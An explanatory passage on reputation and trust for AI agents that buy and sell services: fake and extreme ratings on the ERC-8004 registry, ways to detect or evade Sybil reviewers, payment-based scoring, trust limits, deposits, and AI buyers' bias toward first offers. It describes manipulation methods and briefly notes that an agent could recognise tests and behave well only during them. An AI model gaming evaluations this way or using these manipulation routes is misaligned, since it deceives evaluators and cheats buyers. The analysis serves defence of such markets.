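Most of these agents do not appear to be available to customers. The same stock description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 of them, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

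The feedback is also hard to average because the standard sets no common scale. On Base, 730 records give an agent's revenue instead of a rating. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" score out of 5 and others out of 100, so a score of 4 could be high or very low.

The registry accepts ratings with up to 38 zeros. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack, but one extra rating of 100 would still raise the typical agent's average to 90.

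On Base, that rating costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues compare this with the median revenue of agents whose payments they could trace, which was $0.70, or 259 times as much. The comparison shows that manipulation is cheap, but not that it is profitable, since an attacker would not gain all of an agent's revenue. There is so little money in the market that many of the false ratings may have had a purpose other than profit.

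### The shared-funding test

An account on these blockchains needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

The test can flag innocent people. Two strangers who withdraw currency from the same exchange may receive it from the same wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs running on the blockchain), but describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. A company that pays its customers' first fees would also make them look like one group. The flagged shares are therefore better read as the proportion of reviewers with a common source of money than as the proportion who cheated.

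The behaviour of the largest groups is much stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all the feedback there. On Base, 80 accounts funded by one operator each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then became inactive. The main test would probably have missed this second group because the operator sent the money through a smart contract. An attacker can also evade the test by funding each account from a different source.

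Among agents that still had some feedback left, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, where the flagged reviewers gave lower scores than the others. Much of the activity there looks more like automated posting than paid positive reviews.

### Filtering left to the user

ERC-8004 was designed for other services to rate the reviewers and calculate better scores, not for buyers to trust the raw average. Its summary function makes the user specify which reviewers to count, and its documentation warns that unfiltered scores are open to Sybil attacks. A few services have started calculating scores, such as Helixa, which publishes its own for agents on Base, but only Helixa's users benefit.

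This division of labour keeps the registry simple and lets buyers with different needs use different filters. But it also leaves buyers to decide which reviewers to trust, and an agent that needs a reputation system because it doesn't know which sellers to trust is unlikely to know that about reviewers either.

Filtering feedback by evidence of payment does not yet help. On Base, 770 records included a supposed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of them, the same share as among records with no evidence. The registry does not check these proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry accept only feedback backed by a real payment, or at least mark which feedback is. They also recommend using a median or trimmed average and limiting the total influence of accounts that share a funder.

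### Scoring sellers by payments

Payments could also replace written feedback. Many agents pay through x402, a system launched in 2025 in which a website replies to a request with a price and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. Settled payments appear on a public blockchain. *Anduin*, a 2026 paper by Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle, uses them to rate providers. Circle issues the digital dollar used in most x402 payments, so it has an interest in the result.

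Anduin starts from the providers that a buyer already pays. If an agent buys from a weather service, and other customers of that service also buy from a map service, their payments count in favour of the map service. A fraudster who owns a map service can have fake customers pay it at almost no cost, because the money comes back to the fraudster. But those payments count only if the fake customers have also paid the weather service, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back.

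Ramji and colleagues propose three scoring rules. In an example based on theirs, a buyer has paid the weather service $4. One other customer has paid each service $8, and another has paid each service $1.

- **Maximum flow** gives the map service a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4.
- **Summation** considers the other customers separately. The larger one contributes 4 and the smaller one 1, for a score of 5.
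- **Amplified flow** multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who link the two services, then lets them share the total. The larger customer can use all $8, so the score is 8.

Under all three rules, a fraudster's service can never score more than its fake customers have paid to honest providers, however many accounts the fraudster creates.

The team tested the rules on 66 million payments made between March and August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. For 813 buyers who later paid a new provider, the team checked how often each rule would have ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated how much a fraudster would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

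| Scoring rule | New provider ranked first | Cost of first place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Amplified flow predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting all customers appears even safer only because the leading provider has so many. Under that rule, a place in the top ten costs $848, compared with $1,145 under amplified flow.

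The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days, but the protection is very uneven. The buyers most worth cheating cost the least to reach relative to what they spend. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and a fraudster could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that spending.

### What Anduin assumes

The guarantee holds only if the fraudster controls none of the providers that the buyer already pays. A fraudster could violate this condition by first selling the buyer something cheap and genuine. If the buyer has spent $1 on it, the summation and amplified flow formulas let each fake customer add another $1 to the score of the fraudster's next service. At the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues use, a hundred fake customers would add $100 for about $3.40 in fees. Maximum flow would still limit the gain to $1, but it is the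 least accurate of the three formulas.

The proof also assumes that the fraudster's service has no honest customers, so it does not cover a provider that serves people well for months and then starts to cheat.

Another problem is that Anduin's accuracy measures which provider a buyer chose next, not whether the provider did good work. An agent pays before it sees the result, and about half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, amplified flow's success rate rose to 25.5%. Counting days would also force fraudsters to wait, though the team could not put a price on the delay.

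Finally, the test covers very few buyers. Of the 136,646 active in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and the test includes 813 of those. Anduin has no ratings to offer a buyer with no payment history, and it cannot rate a new seller until a connected customer has tried that seller.

### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) treats trust as a spending limit instead of a score. Each agent extends trust to others, measured in money. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust from buyer to seller can cover it, and that amount of trust is tied up until the buyer reports back. If the buyer is satisfied, the trust becomes available again and the buyer extends more to the seller directly. If the report is bad, the tied-up trust is lost.

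If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they can never have more than $20 at risk with that fraudster at one time. In simulations, adding 10,000 fraudulent identities did not change this limit. Under policies that counted everyone's positive feedback, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

New sellers get their first trust from a small set of accounts that the system's founders chose as honest. A seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust, so a fraudster who pays $20 and immediately steals $20 gains nothing. The fee resembles the entry fees described earlier, but it rises with the damage the newcomer could do.

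Dishonest buyers can also abuse the system by paying for good service and then reporting it as bad, which destroys trust between honest agents along the chain. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of each chain. With a maximum of ten links, every dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of trust among those agents.

This safety also makes many honest payments fail. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. Even with generous limits on the length and number of chains, only half went through, mostly because the two parties lacked enough trust between them. On a dense artificial network of 8,192 agents, every payment went through under similar settings, so the problem might fade as a market grows. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum also costs between 4 and 21 cents, far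 too much for a typical one-cent purchase.

AgentValve limits the loss at any one moment, but not the total over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system treats the lack of a report as neutral and restores trust in the seller, who can then cheat again. A seller can also earn a higher limit through honest work and then use all of it for one large theft.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

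*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this last strategy. A better reputation and a longer record bring an agent more business. In each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly and collect a fee, or take part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money a month, earns 6% in fees and could steal 70%. Its owner values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Ignoring the cost of doing good work, earning $60 a month forever is worth $600 today, while theft brings in $700. If starting again under a new identity costs the owner $500, after allowing for what that identity will earn, theft is worth only $200 and the owner does better by staying honest. If the agent handles $10,000 a month, honest work is worth $6,000 and theft is worth $6,500 after the same $500 cost, so the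 owner does better by cheating. Cheating becomes the more profitable choice once the agent handles more than $5,000 a month.

In this simple case, where reputations change very slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ(1 − β) > f

where θ is the share of the money that the agent could steal, β is the present value of a dollar in the next period, and f is the fee. If the owner in the example were more patient and valued next month's dollar at 95 cents, honest work would be worth $1,200 for every $1,000 of monthly business. A better reputation would then make the agent safer. The same five-star record can therefore be a reason for trust or a warning, depending on how much the agent can take at once and how long its owner expects to stay in business.

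A deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating. If the agent has to deposit 20% of the money it handles and loses the deposit when it cheats, theft from $1,000 of business brings in only $500. If the owner could have earned 3% a month on the $200 deposit, monthly income from honest work falls from $60 to $54, and the value of staying honest falls from $600 to $540. That is still more than theft brings in, and the same is true at every size of business.

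Deposits work less well when the money could earn more elsewhere. In the version with the patient owner, an honest agent gives up a return of 5.5% a month on $200, which is worth $220 over time, while a cheat loses the $200 only once. The deposit therefore costs the honest agent more than the dishonest one. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the simple case, this still never makes cheating profitable where it wasn't before, as long as the fee remains larger than the cost of the deposit. But deposits can also lower the quality of honest work, because they reduce the profit on each customer and so give the agent less reason to spend money on attracting more customers through good service.

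In the model, a bad rating also appears to be a weaker punishment than the loss of an identity. A cheat who keeps the same identity keeps a long record and, with it, some customers. In the numerical results, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the cheat had to start from nothing. However, a forced restart deters less as new identities become cheaper and easier to build up.

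These results come from equations with illustrative numbers, not from data on real agents, and they depend on the assumption that a cheat always loses the deposit. If someone has to prove the theft and succeeds only half the time, the $200 deposit deters only as much as a certain loss of $100. Theft would then be worth $600 and honesty $540, and a large enough agent would again do better by cheating.

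### How AI buyers choose

A good record helps a seller only if buyers consider it. In a simulation called *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had AI agents search for, question and pay other agents that represented fictional contractors and Mexican restaurants. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

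In a market where AI agents favor the first offers they receive, a seller would gain more from a faster server than from better service. The models also made worse choices as the market grew, and Bansal and colleagues found them vulnerable to manipulation. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. Researchers could test each new model by showing it the same offers in different orders, with and without a forged rating or credential, and measuring how often its choice changes.

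### Tying an agent to its principal

Deposits and bans would deter more cheating if they applied to the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting identity on the blockchain but does not tie that identity to anyone who can be held responsible. If an owner abandons a cheating agent and registers another, the registry does not link the two.

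A marketplace could require a verified company or person, the agent's principal, to take responsibility for each agent, and publish one record for all of that principal's agents. A new agent would then start with its principal's history, which would also help honest firms whose new agents have no ratings yet. Ratings from a thousand agents with the same principal would count as one opinion. Xiong and colleagues recommend a limit of this kind on each principal's influence. People could still evade the requirement with shell companies and borrowed names, as they do in ordinary marketplaces, but each would cost much more than a new blockchain account.

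Whether anyone can impose such a rule depends on the market. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish between agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents on open networks with no central authority. An organisation can switch off its own agents, and a shared marketplace can require verification for entry. On an open network nobody can require it, although buyers can refuse to deal with agents that have no known principal. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

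### What could make agents easier to rate

Software has some advantages over people, both as a rater and as the thing being rated. Most of the points below are inferences from how agents work, since there is little evidence yet from real markets.

An agent can keep a complete log of a job, including what the buyer asked for, what arrived and when, while a human customer usually remembers only an impression. The buyer's log is more useful than the seller's because a dishonest seller can edit its own.

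A buying agent can also rate every job, so disappointments would not go unrecorded as they did on eBay when buyers left no feedback. Software does not skip ratings out of boredom or inflate them out of pity for the seller, though a developer could still train or instruct it to be generous.

Payment records could prove that a transaction took place, but only if each agent has its own payment address. Xiong and colleagues often could not tell which agent a payment was for, because several agents shared a wallet. Reviewers on Base cited 669 payments by reference number, and 668 of them had gone to a single account that held money for many sellers.

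Buyers can also test an agent repeatedly, which would be expensive with a plumber. At one cent a request, 100 secret test jobs cost $1. If the agent passes them all, and the tests resemble ordinary work, its failure rate is probably below 3%. Testing works best where software can check the answers. Reid and colleagues note that errors in code surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer. An agent that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests.

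### What makes them harder to rate

The owner of an AI agent can make any number of copies of it at almost no cost. A dishonest human seller who opens ten shops has to do the work of running them all, whereas copies of an agent can build up ten good records at once, which the owner can then use one at a time to cheat buyers. Copies would be less of a problem if buyers could recognise them, because a failure by one would then be evidence about all the others.

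Raters can be copies too, even when nobody is cheating. If a hundred companies each use the same AI model to judge a supplier's work, they may all miss the same mistake. Their accounts and principals are separate, so an identity check would count a hundred raters. With n raters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the average of their ratings is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

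independent raters. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred raters are worth about five, and at 0.5 they are worth about two. No study cited here has measured the correlation among AI raters in a real market. But every model in the Magentic Marketplace experiments favoured the first offer, which suggests that using several different models would not remove every shared error. A seller who discovers what one popular model likes could also please all the buyers who use it.

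Finally, the agent behind a name can change suddenly. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can edit the description it points to, or replace the underlying model without editing anything. A provider might build its record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. If it had 1,000 ratings averaging 4.8 stars and the cheaper model averaged only 3 over the next 100 ratings, its overall average would still be above 4.6.

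When a provider changes the model behind an agent, buyers may not notice as quickly as a restaurant's regular customers notice a new chef, and the agent can do far more jobs in the meantime. A marketplace could start a new score whenever a provider changed its model, but it would need a way to detect undeclared changes. The part of ERC-8004 for independent checks allows for proofs from secure hardware about how an agent runs. Without such proofs, buyers could repeat their test jobs at random intervals and give recent ratings more weight.
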